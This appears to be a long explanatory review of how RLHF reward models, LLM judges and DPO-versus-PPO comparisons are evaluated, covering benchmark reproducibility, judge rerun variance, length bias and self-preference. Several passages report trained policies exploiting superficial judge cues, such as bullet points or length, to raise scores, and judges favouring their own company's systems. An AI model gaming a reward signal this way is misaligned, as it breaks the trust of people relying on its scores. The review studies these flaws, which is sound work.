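One study trained four language models with 13 reward models each, then tested how well ordinary accuracy and a version that ignores errors on low-scoring answers predicted the gain in gold score. The adjusted version usually predicted the gain better, but its correlation was still below 0.4 and in some settings negative, so it is not yet a reliable replacement for ordinary accuracy.

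### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models are language models that write out their reasons before choosing the better of two answers. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two of these, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% |
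| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| PPE, human votes | 65.1% | 65.2% |

The researchers then used each reward model to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with PPO. The policy earned +1 when the reward model preferred its answer to a reference answer and −1 otherwise. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average result on eight outside tests rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B as the reward model, but collapsed with RRM-32B.

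Lai and colleagues trace the difference to the reasons that reward models write for their verdicts. In their example, someone describes a presentation that went badly, and the reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic answer to a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic one has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts can learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair of answers and check whether the reward model's reasons matched it. On HelpSteer3, the reasons didn't match for 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

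They propose counting a verdict only if both the choice and the reasons are right. This stricter score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the policies' results, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. But the correlations cover just seven reward models, and the contrast depends heavily on the collapsed run, RRM-32B. Without it, the correlation rises to between 0.65 and 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and is 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score.

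One pair of runs also doesn't fit the pattern. Training Qwen3-14B further on correct verdicts alone lowered its stricter score on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the policy trained on it did slightly better than the policy trained on the earlier version (59.4 against 59.1). Another risk is that the same model wrote the reference explanations and graded the reasons against them. A check against human annotators showed good agreement but covered only 53 cases.

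Other evidence suggests that reward models that write out their reasons don't always train better policies. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained two kinds of reward model for creative writing, one that reasons before giving a verdict and one that gives only a verdict. The reasoning models were more accurate on stored stories at every size, but the verdict-only models trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, as judged by a larger gold reward model. The two kinds were also trained with different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause, and a follow-up with a different gold model was inconclusive.

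### Necessary but not sufficient?

Malik and colleagues defend accuracy benchmarks, arguing that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF. They advise developers to train their own reward model with the top-ranked model's data and settings, starting from a model in the same family as their policy, rather than download the top-ranked one.

The evidence supports a modest version of this defence. In their PPO runs, the two reward models that scored 6.1% and 22.1% left the policy far worse or no better, so a very low score was a good warning. The one that scored 41.4% still raised the policy from 54.1 to 56.4, about as much as the best Llama-based reward model, which scored 69.5%. High accuracy isn't strictly necessary either. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that puts almost every pair in the wrong order can still improve a policy quickly if it gives one excellent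 answer a very high score, though this is an extreme case that no developer would plan on.

A prerequisite is of limited help in choosing between good candidates. Every reward model that scored at least 49.8% in the PPO runs had passed any reasonable minimum, and beyond that point the reward model's family and training data mattered more than its score. The benchmark can still save money by ruling out broken reward models before an expensive training run, and for best-of-n it is a reasonable guide to the final choice. For PPO, benchmark accuracy alone does not show that a new reward model trains better policies.

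### When the batch size changes the score

A reward model's benchmark score can change even when the model and the answers it scores are fixed. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a user of the RewardBench software who tested a public reward model on stored preference pairs from UltraFeedback and changed only the batch size, the number of texts processed at once. The accuracy was 0.429, 0.476 and 0.480 with batch sizes of 1, 2 and 3, respectively.

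The maintainers found several causes:

- Texts in a batch must have equal length, so the software pads short ones and may cut long ones. Many reward models read their score at a marker that ends the text, and cutting can remove the marker.
- Some reward models had faulty code. One type gave five identical copies of a text scores between −1.98 and −2.74.
- The user had not applied the chat template, the format in which the reward model expects a conversation.
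- Many public reward models produce several output numbers where the software expects one.
- Rounding errors depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers, and batch size can change that order.

Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. On a calculator that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Language models usually run with 16-bit numbers, which keep only a few digits, and computing a score takes a great many additions.

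Such an error only matters if the two answers have nearly the same score. Here the reward model scored the preferred answers 0.09 points lower than the rejected ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.2 within each group. It hardly distinguished between the two groups, so a small error could probably have reversed the order of many pairs.

The maintainers turned off truncation and moved the padding to the start of each text. Accuracy then ranged from 46.5% to 47.9% for batch sizes from 1 to 20. With the correct template as well, it ranged from 45.2% to 46.1%. They also made the software report the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, expecting reward models with wide gaps to be more stable. Their results don't clearly show this. A strong reward model with an average gap of 2.6 varied from 76.4% to 77.6%, about as much as a weaker one with a gap of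 0.8.

Interconnects concludes that an error of 1% to 3% is unavoidable for most results of this kind. That is larger than the 0.6-point gap between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B and many gaps between neighboring models on a leaderboard. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that raising numerical precision to 32 bits greatly reduced such differences when language models wrote answers, but this also takes more memory and computing time.

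Repeating a test with the same settings can hide variation that appears when the settings change. In *Factorized Context Attention* (2026), changing the batch size from 1 to 8 altered 5 or 6 of a model's 225 answers, depending on the method of answering, while repeated runs at one batch size agreed exactly. Two groups using different batch sizes can therefore each get a stable score and still disagree. Running RewardBench 2 on an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about eight minutes, so trying several batch sizes and reporting the range adds little time.

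## Language models as judges of finished systems

A reward-model benchmark scores existing answers, so it can't show how well a newly trained policy writes. To measure that without hiring raters, researchers usually use a judge model, a language model that compares answers from finished systems. It works much like a simulated annotator, except that researchers report its judgments as results rather than using them for training.

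### From two answers to a win rate

The researchers start with a fixed list of prompts and a reference system's stored answers to them. The new system answers the same prompts. For each prompt, software sends the judge model a single text containing the judging instructions, the prompt and both answers, without naming the systems that wrote them. The software then converts the verdict into a number from 0 (the reference wins) to 1 (the new system wins). The win rate is the average of these numbers over all prompts.

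*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two best-known benchmarks of this kind work. One is AlpacaEval, which grew out of AlpacaFarm and has 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the reference answers and is also the default judge. It replies with a single letter to indicate which answer is better, and the software records each letter's probability. If the letter for the new system has a probability of 70%, that prompt counts as 0.7 of a win.

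Arena-Hard takes 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. The judge first writes its own answer, then compares answers from two systems and picks one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for the first answer to a strong preference for the second, with a tie in the middle. The software does this twice per prompt, swapping the order of the answers. Version 2.0 adds 250 creative-writing prompts and uses newer models as references and judges.

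The score also depends on how verdicts are converted to numbers. Suppose the judge strongly prefers the new system in one order and slightly prefers the reference in the other. Arena-Hard counts a strong preference as three wins and a slight one as one, so the new system gets three wins out of four, or 75%. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) instead spaces the five verdicts equally, which gives 62.5% for the same pair.

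A win rate judged by a language model has the same sampling error, based on a limited set of prompts, as one judged by human raters. It can also change when both systems' answers stay the same, if somebody reruns the judge, rewrites its instructions or replaces it with another model.

### Running the same judge again

Developers try to make a judge repeatable by pinning it (always calling the same version of the model) and setting its temperature to zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. At zero, the model should always choose the most probable word.

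Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how much verdicts vary across repeated comparisons at the default temperature of 1. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared the same pairs of answers to 29 questions 50 times each, in shuffled order. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question went against the majority verdict for that question. About three in ten questions had no dissenting verdicts, and a similar share had more than 20%. At temperature zero, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, so verdicts in everyday comparisons are probably more consistent.

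Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested four pinned judges at temperature zero on a larger scale, with ten runs on answers from ten systems. The chance that two runs disagreed on the same comparison ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was about 5% on both benchmarks. Ayyagari did not switch off caching, in which a cloud service returns a stored reply to a repeated request, so the true rates may be higher, and caching could explain some of Haiku's consistency. The variation may come from the same kind of rounding that made RewardBench scores depend on batch size, but Ayyagari could not check this from outside the service.

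The percentages in these two papers measure different things. If a judge picks one answer in 80% of runs, 20% of its verdicts are in the minority, but two runs disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Yagubyan reads the 13.6% as the share of verdicts a rerun would change, but by this arithmetic that share should be higher.

Most verdicts stay the same when the judge is run again. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard, the verdict changed at least once in ten runs on 12.5% of comparisons. On those comparisons, pairs of runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

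### Changing the instructions

Some of a judge model's verdicts would change even if the same prompt were run again, so a test of a new prompt needs a rerun of the old one for comparison. Yagubyan reworded the judging prompt without changing its meaning and got a different majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, but did not rerun the original prompt.

Yorke used GPT-4.1, pinned to one version and set to temperature zero, to compare GPT-4.1 mini with o3-mini on 500 Arena-Hard prompts. Yorke tested eight sets of instructions for the judge, running each at least twice on the same day. Three runs with the standard instructions gave scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. These scores differ by only about a point, but pairs of runs disagreed on the outcome (win, tie or loss) for 21.2% of prompts on average.

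| Instructions | Average score | Outcomes that differ from the standard run | Expected from reruns alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.5 | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| Described as a test of coding help | 53.9 | 23.3% | 19.5% |
| Accuracy comes first | 53.0 | 26.9% | 20.2% |
| Verdict only, no reasoning | 49.4 | 41.6% | 13.4% |
| Accuracy first and verdict only | 49.5 | 46.6% | 11.6% |

The last column averages the rerun rates of the two sets of instructions being compared. Putting accuracy first changed outcomes 6.7 percentage points more often than reruns alone would, but the score hardly moved. Describing the task as coding help had a small effect, mostly on the mathematics prompts, where the description was false. On the coding prompts, the effect was indistinguishable from that of a rerun.

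Asking the judge for only a verdict had the largest effect of any single change. The share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, and the score fell by 4.1 points. The change also removed the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause. However, the verdict-only judge was more consistent, with only 5.6% of outcomes changing on a rerun. Selecting instructions by repeatability would therefore have favored this judge without showing whether its verdicts were any better.

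Yorke's rerun rate of 21.2% is more than twice the highest that Ayyagari found. The two systems were almost equally good, which makes many prompts close calls, and each outcome combines two verdicts, either of which can change. Yorke suggests that reasoning before the verdict may matter most, since the judges that gave only a verdict changed 2% to 7% of outcomes. That can't fully account for the gap, because Ayyagari's judges also wrote an explanation first.

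### Why the total holds while verdicts change

Between the first two standard runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini, so nearly all the changes cancelled out. If each change is equally likely to favour either model, the two counts typically differ by about √105, or 10 prompts. Most changes are between a tie and a win or loss, and each of these moves the score by half a win, or 0.1 points on a test of this size. The total should therefore move by about 1 point, as it did.

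This cancelling happens only if the changes favour neither system. The verdict-only instructions moved outcomes more in one direction than the other, and averaging over any number of prompts would not remove that imbalance.

Unstable individual verdicts are mostly harmless for a developer who only wants to know which of two systems is better overall. In Ayyagari's ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro, no system went from beating the reference to losing to it, and the same five systems always made up the top five. Rankings are less stable when many systems perform similarly. When Yorke ranked GPT-4.1 mini against 27 other models using the three standard runs, it came 11th, 7th and 11th.

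Individual verdicts matter when a developer uses them as preference labels, to find prompts on which a new version got worse, or to flag answers for a safety review. About a fifth of the prompts selected this way could be different after a rerun, even though the reported win rate would look the same. Most of the changes in Yorke's reruns were into or out of a tie, and only 2% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. A pipeline that discards ties would therefore keep a different set of pairs each time, but the preferred answer in a pair would seldom change.

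### Swapping the judge

In an earlier round of tests, Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash under the same instructions. This changed 38.3% of the outcomes, but the total changed by only 0.2 points. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead changed slightly fewer outcomes (35.0%) but lowered the total by 4 points.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested whether replacing the judge changes how systems rank. They preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses, sample and analysis before collecting the verdicts. Five language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each judged 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, in both orders. The answers came from nine systems, and a visitor had already voted for one answer in each pair. If a judge's two verdicts on a pair contradicted each other, the researchers counted a tie.

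Kendall's τ measures how closely each judge's ranking matches the voters' ranking. It is the share of system pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last column shows how often the judge agreed with voters on the 23 pairs where voters had a statistically clear preference, counting only the pairs where the judge's own preference was also clear.

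| Judge | Kendall's τ | System pairs in the opposite order (of 36) | Clear preferences that match the voters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 | 7 of 14 |

Han and Kim predicted a median τ above 0.8, but it was 0.67, and only two of the five judges exceeded 0.8. GPT-6 Luna's ranking of the systems was barely related to the voters' ranking.

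GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, so its result may reflect that setting more than the model. Han and Kim also dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results, for what they describe as logistical reasons. With only nine systems, a few close pairs can change τ substantially. The study measures agreement with voters, who may reward presentation over correctness, so it doesn't show that the two cheap judges at the top of the table are better than Claude Opus 5.5.

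Ayyagari also tested whether judges reproduced 15 orderings expected in advance, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 12 held in all ten runs, but only eight held in every run with every judge. A single contrary run is enough to fail this test. If each ordering only has to hold in most runs, 10 of the 15 hold for every judge. Some of the disagreement on Arena-Hard may come from long answers that the software cut off, which judges could treat differently.

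Judges differ even more in the absolute scores they give. On MT-Bench, an older test in which the judge grades single answers from 1 to 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave ten systems an average score of 9.6, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same systems 7.6. MT-Bench scores from papers that used different judges therefore can't be compared.

### Length bias and its correction

Judge models tend to favour longer answers, so a system can raise its win rate by writing more. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues added a statistical correction to AlpacaEval. Its basic idea is to fit a curve to the verdicts in which

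log odds of a win = a + b × (difference in length)

and then to calculate the win rate with the difference set to zero. Suppose the new system's answers are all one unit longer than the reference's, and the other systems' results suggest that b = 0.5. If a = 0.2, the log odds are 0.7 and the raw win rate is 67%. Without the length term, the log odds are 0.2 and the corrected win rate is 55%.

The correction treats length as separate from quality. If an answer is longer because it includes a step the user needs, the correction takes away credit the system earned. In AlpacaFarm, people also preferred longer answers, so removing the effect of length entirely may not bring a judge closer to human opinion.

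In Ayyagari's paper, all three judges with complete AlpacaEval results ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter. After a correction for length, the winner depended on the judge and the correction method. But Qwen3-Next-80B beat the larger Qwen3-235B with every judge, both before and after correction, so length can't explain that result.

Different corrections can also rank the same systems differently. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite beat Gemini 2.5 Flash on the prompts where each system's answer was within 25% of the reference's length. A fitted curve like the one above put Flash slightly ahead, at 86.3% against 85.4%.

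Arena-Hard 2.0 has a similar adjustment that covers formatting as well as length. Both adjustments change the overall score but not the individual verdicts, so a developer who uses those verdicts as preference labels still trains the policy to write long responses.

### Judges and their own model families

A judge's bias towards its own answers is hard to detect, because those answers may actually be better. One solution, used in *Beyond the Surface*, is to measure the bias as the gap between the scores a judge gives its own answers and separate "gold" judgements of their quality.

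Han and Kim used the voters as the standard. For each company's systems, they calculated how much higher the judge scored them than the voters did, with a win counting as 1 and a tie as 0.5. Then they compared the difference for the judge's own company with the difference for the others. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured Google's systems by 0.19, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured Anthropic's by 0.17 and 0.13. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine systems, while both of these Claude judges ranked it fourth.

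A preference for systems from the judge's own company does not fully explain the pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked Anthropic's systems down, and GPT-6 Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's systems but scored Anthropic's 0.25 higher than voters did. Every judge scored the systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than voters did, although neither company made any of the judges.

Some apparent favouritism may be incompetence. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a judge may choose its own answer to a question that it cannot solve. A model that gets a mathematics problem wrong will probably also fail to recognise the correct solution when it acts as the judge. It might have chosen the same wrong answer even if another model had written it.

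In Yagubyan's paper, GPT-4o-mini preferred answer A on 21 of the 29 questions, which Yagubyan reads as a bias towards whichever answer comes first. But A is also the label for the answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote, and the order was shuffled. If A refers to who wrote the answer, position can't explain the result, but GPT-4o-mini's preference for its own answers could. Yagubyan lists this preference as a possible confound.

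AlpacaEval's default judge also generated the reference answers. A bias toward its own answers would lower every other system's win rate, but would not necessarily change how those systems rank against each other. If the judge also favors answers that resemble its own, a system trained to imitate it could gain an advantage.

### A small gain under two judges and three prompts

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, by Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) at Apple, is an example of a training paper that uses such checks. It builds on GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each according to how it compares with the rest of the group. Their variant, P-GRPO, compares each answer's reward with past rewards for users with similar tastes, so that easily pleased users do not dominate training.

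They had two judge models compare the answers of systems trained with the two methods, using three versions of the judging prompt. One dataset, KGRec, asks for a description of the next song a user will play, and the other, Goodreads, asks for a book review. These are P-GRPO's win rates:

| Judging prompt | KGRec, judged by GPT-OSS-120B | KGRec, judged by Gemma-2-27B | Goodreads, judged by GPT-OSS-120B | Goodreads, judged by Gemma-2-27B |
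|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 51.8% | 52.6% | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| Structured | 54.6% | 55.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Strict criteria | 50.1% | 56.0% | 68.3% | 67.3% |

Wang and colleagues stress that every figure is above 50%. This is convincing for Goodreads, where the smallest gain (17 points) is more than twice the spread between judges and prompts (8 points). For KGRec, however, the spread (6 points) is larger than the average gain (3.4 points).

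Sampling error also matters for KGRec, and the table has no confidence intervals. A win rate of 0.5 + e must be measured on about 1/e² prompts to be two standard errors above an even split. The average KGRec result would need around 900 prompts, and a win rate of 50.1% would need a million.

Six figures above 50% are also weaker evidence than they look, because all six come from judgments of the same answers. If P-GRPO's answers happened to be slightly better in this training run, that alone could put all six figures above 50%. The judges agreed only moderately on single comparisons, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 for KGRec and 0.46 for Goodreads (0 would be chance). The checks make it less likely that a judge's quirks explain the Goodreads result, but they can't show whether a second training run would reproduce it.

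### Repeated trials and swapped order

Averaging several runs reduces a judge's random variation. In Yagubyan's data at temperature 1, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 trials 87% of the time. It took about 3 trials to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. Extra trials help most on moderately difficult questions. If a judge picks one answer 80% of the time, the majority of 11 trials will pick that answer 99% of the time. If the judge picks it only 55% of the time, the majority of 11 trials will pick it 63% of the time. In that case, calling the pair a tie would be more sensible than running more trials.

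Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for any published result, but repeated runs do little to separate systems with similar scores. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged Arena-Hard, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring systems were too close to separate. A perfectly repeatable judge could not have separated those six pairs either, because most of the uncertainty came from the limited number of prompts. A team that can afford five times as many verdicts would often do better to add new prompts than to repeat the same ones.

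Repeating the judgment also doesn't remove a judge's biases. Han and Kim sampled up to 100 verdicts per pair of systems to see how many a judge needed to settle on the voters' preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 needed only 25 on 22 of 23 pairs. On eight of those pairs, that was fewer than the number of human votes needed. GPT-6 Luna never settled on the voters' preference for 16 pairs.

Judging each pair of answers in both orders addresses position bias, a judge's tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears. A judge that always picks the first answer will choose each system once, and the two verdicts cancel to a tie. In Han and Kim's study, the judges gave consistent results in both orders on 79% to 89% of comparisons, so using a single order would have hidden a contradiction in at least one comparison in ten. Swapping doubles the number of judgments, and it doesn't show whether an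 inconsistent judge has a position bias or varies at random.

### Panels of judges and their shared errors

Adding judges from other companies should help if the judges make different mistakes. Han and Kim tested this with the three cheap judges. When a single judge had a clear preference between two systems, it matched the voters' preference 80% of the time on average. When two judges from different companies agreed, the figure was 90%.

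Nearly all of that gain came from catching GPT-6 Luna's mistakes, but pairs of judges that included Luna reached a shared conclusion on only 8 of the 23 pairs of systems. Pairing Claude Haiku 4.5 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite brought no gain, because both made their only error on the same pair of systems. A majority vote of all five judges had a τ of 0.78, which is worse than either of those two judges alone.

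Shared mistakes limit what a panel of judges can do. Each of the three cheap judges disagreed with the voter on roughly a third of comparisons. If their disagreements were independent, all three would disagree with the voter 3.5% of the time, but they did so 15.8% of the time. Careless votes must explain some of the gap, since a vote for the worse answer makes every competent judge disagree with the voter. Han and Kim had only one vote per comparison, so they could not separate careless votes from the judges' shared mistakes.

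They also cite other supporting evidence. When all twelve judges in an Arena team analysis of answers from 2026 chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Guneet Kohli found that a panel of nine judges made strongly correlated errors on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Voter noise is a less likely explanation for that result because these questions don't depend on a visitor's taste. The best single judge did at least as well as the panel.

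A standard formula gives a sense of the loss. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their verdicts reduces the error as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges would. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are worth two. Adding a tenth with the same correlation would hardly help, whereas a few hundred human votes could show which of the nine to trust for the task.

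### Open judges and JudgeArena

Companies update and retire the models they offer through cloud services, and once a judge is retired, no one can reproduce its benchmark scores. GPT-4o, which many published evaluations used, is one example. If the judge's weights are public, another group can keep a copy and run the same model years later. Yorke cites a 2024 study by Schroeder and Wood-Doughty that found no variation between runs of open judges on local machines at temperature zero.

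Lushtaku and colleagues built JudgeArena to make this practical. It runs AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and a multilingual version of Arena-Hard through one program, in which the user can change the judge without changing anything else. Each run saves the verdicts together with the settings, prompts and software versions that produced them. By default, the judge gives each answer a score from 0 to 10, and the program turns the scores into a probability:

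P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3 × (score of B − score of A)))

JudgeArena counts scores of 10 and 9 as 57% of a win and scores of 10 and 1 as 94%, so a narrow preference affects the total less than a clear one. Its results are not comparable with the original benchmarks' published leaderboards because those benchmarks use a different form of verdict.

Open judges did as well as closed ones in the researchers' tests. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, and the closed Gemini 3.1 Flash both agreed with Chatbot Arena voters at a kappa of 0.17, but Gemma cost about half as much. This is low agreement, though the researchers reached only about 0.2 when they labelled 200 examples themselves.

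Runs with the same saved settings can still differ because graphics processors can round differently. Lushtaku and colleagues also acknowledge that people who are free to choose the judge and prompt can tune the evaluation until their own method looks good. They supply a default configuration and ask users to publish the saved settings so that others can at least see what was changed.

JudgeArena can also estimate a system's Chatbot Arena rating without new human votes. Its estimates for 20 models were off by 54 points on average. A model rated 54 points above another would be expected to win 58% of the votes between them. The estimates are accurate enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but they would not have separated the nine policies that Frick and colleagues trained with different reward models, because those policies' ratings from human votes spanned only 44 points.

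## Comparing training methods across papers and benchmarks

Even an error-free judge compares two trained policies rather than the methods used to train them. A policy's score also depends on the starting model, the training prompts, how many settings the researchers tried, when they stopped training, how far they let the policy move from the starting model, the details of their code, and chance. Any of these can make one method score higher than another. Most of them contribute to the long-running dispute over whether DPO or PPO works better.

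### What unequal tuning is worth

Every training method has settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the KL penalty β. Researchers usually try several values and report the best result. Suppose the settings make no real difference, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of three runs is then on average 1.3 points (0.85 standard deviations) above the mean, and the best of ten is 2.3 points (1.54 standard deviations) above it.

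If researchers try ten settings for their own method and three for an older one, their method will lead by a point on average even if the two are equally good. It will score higher 10 times in 13, because the highest of 13 equivalent runs is equally likely to be any of them. In practice, some settings are better than others, so a wider search also brings a real gain.

Researchers can separate the real part of a gain from the lucky part by retraining with the chosen settings and new random seeds. A seed is the number from which a program derives its random choices, such as the order of the training data. Only the real part of the gain remains in the new runs. Measuring a small difference this way takes many runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, a one-point lead equals two standard errors only with 18 runs per method.

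### A large lead for PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, set out to explain why leading chatbots used PPO while DPO did best on academic benchmarks. They trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with PPO, DPO and iterative DPO, in which the policy generates new answers, a reward model labels them, and training repeats. A separate reward model gave average scores of 0.718 to PPO, 0.678 to iterative DPO and 0.611 to DPO.

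GPT-4 also compared the PPO and DPO policies on 100 prompts. PPO won 42, lost 30 and tied 28. Its lead of 12 wins in 72 decided comparisons is only 1.4 standard errors from an even split. Human raters preferred PPO on 45 prompts and DPO on 29, with 26 ties, and agreed with GPT-4 60% of the time.

PPO's lead over DPO was much larger on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness, but it depended heavily on the starting model and the data. When the starting model was fine-tuned only on general instructions, 55.4% of the DPO policy's answers were safe, compared with 99.5% for PPO. When the starting model was also fine-tuned on the dataset's safe answers, DPO rose to 71.8% and PPO was almost unchanged at 99.6%. DPO's result depended more than PPO's on how well the starting policy matched the stored answers, as expected with off-policy data.

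Xu and colleagues then removed the pairs in which both answers were unsafe, followed by the pairs in which both were safe. These are the results for the smallest dataset:

| | Safe answers | Harm score (lower is better) | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 95.8% | −6.82 | −2.86 |
| PPO | 94.9% | −4.51 | −8.04 |

DPO did better than PPO on all three measures. PPO's reward model learned only about safety from the pairs left in the reduced dataset, and the policy often refused to answer. The scores in the paper's main comparison match the runs in which DPO used this reduced dataset and PPO used the full one, so it did not compare the methods on the same data. The two methods also seem to have started from different models.

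PPO's largest lead came in programming, where unit tests can check the answers. On CodeContest, a set of competition problems, the starting model solved 15.2%, PPO raised this to 22.4%, and DPO lowered it to zero. Xu and colleagues report that the DPO policy wrote meaningless code, so its score looks more like the result of a failed training run than a fair measure of the method. PPO also received the test results for its new answers as a reward, so this experiment is weak evidence about learning from people's preferences.

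The researchers also tuned the two methods differently. For PPO, they kept the checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy during training) that scored highest on validation data. For DPO, they used one learning rate, tried β values from 0.05 to 0.2, and reported the best result from several batch sizes. That β range excludes 0.01, the value another group chose after its own search.

### A small lead for PPO

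*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts every run in its main comparison from Tülu 2 13B, an open model that had been fine-tuned on a broad mix of instructions. DPO used the same preference pairs as PPO's reward model, and PPO used the prompts from those pairs for training. Scores are averages over 11 benchmarks covering skills such as coding, reasoning and safety, and the starting model scored 56.8.

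| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. If the methods were equally good, PPO would win all five comparisons one time in 32, so the lead is probably real under these conditions. But the choice of dataset mattered about nine times as much, since the best dataset beat the worst by 6.3 points with either method. Across all 14 datasets in the study, average scores with DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

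The paper reports no repeated runs with different seeds, but it lists two scores for the same set-up, 62.2 in the main results and 61.7 in an appendix. If these come from separate runs, they give a hint of how much scores vary between runs, and the difference between them is almost as large as PPO's average lead.

PPO's advantage over DPO also varied by skill. PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding, with a lead on every dataset, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where DPO made the policy much less safe. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety score was 0.2 points lower than DPO's on average. A paper that used only AlpacaEval 2 would have reported a 3.4-point lead for PPO, five times its overall average lead.

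PPO and DPO both received some tuning in pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. On UltraFeedback, PPO took about three days to train and DPO took nine hours, so a lab with a fixed budget could try about eight DPO settings for each PPO run. The comparison tests which method produces the better policy when computing time doesn't matter.

PPO can use extra prompts without labels, which is an advantage, but a comparison also has to hold these prompts fixed. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, PPO raised the GSM8K score from 46% to 62%. Changing the prompts can also lower scores. In a later experiment with Llama 3 8B, replacing some of the prompts with mathematics and coding ones lowered the overall average from 65.8 to 58.9. The same change lowered the Tülu model's average by only 0.4 points. About half of the larger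 drop came from reasoning, and a second run could have shown whether the prompts or chance caused it.

### Why the two results differ

Xu and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues both trained on HH-RLHF, but Xu's group found a clear lead for PPO over DPO, while Ivison's group found a lead of 0.1 points. The results don't contradict each other, because the experiments differed. Xu's group started from a smaller model and scored the answers with a reward model, which measures something close to what PPO optimises. Ivison's group mostly tested skills that HH-RLHF does little to teach, and their DPO runs used a much lower β.

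PPO probably has a small advantage over DPO when the data and starting model suit both methods, but that advantage can grow or reverse when they don't. In later PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, replacing one reasonably accurate reward model with another changed the average score by up to 6 points, far more than the average difference between DPO and PPO.

### Distance and checkpoints

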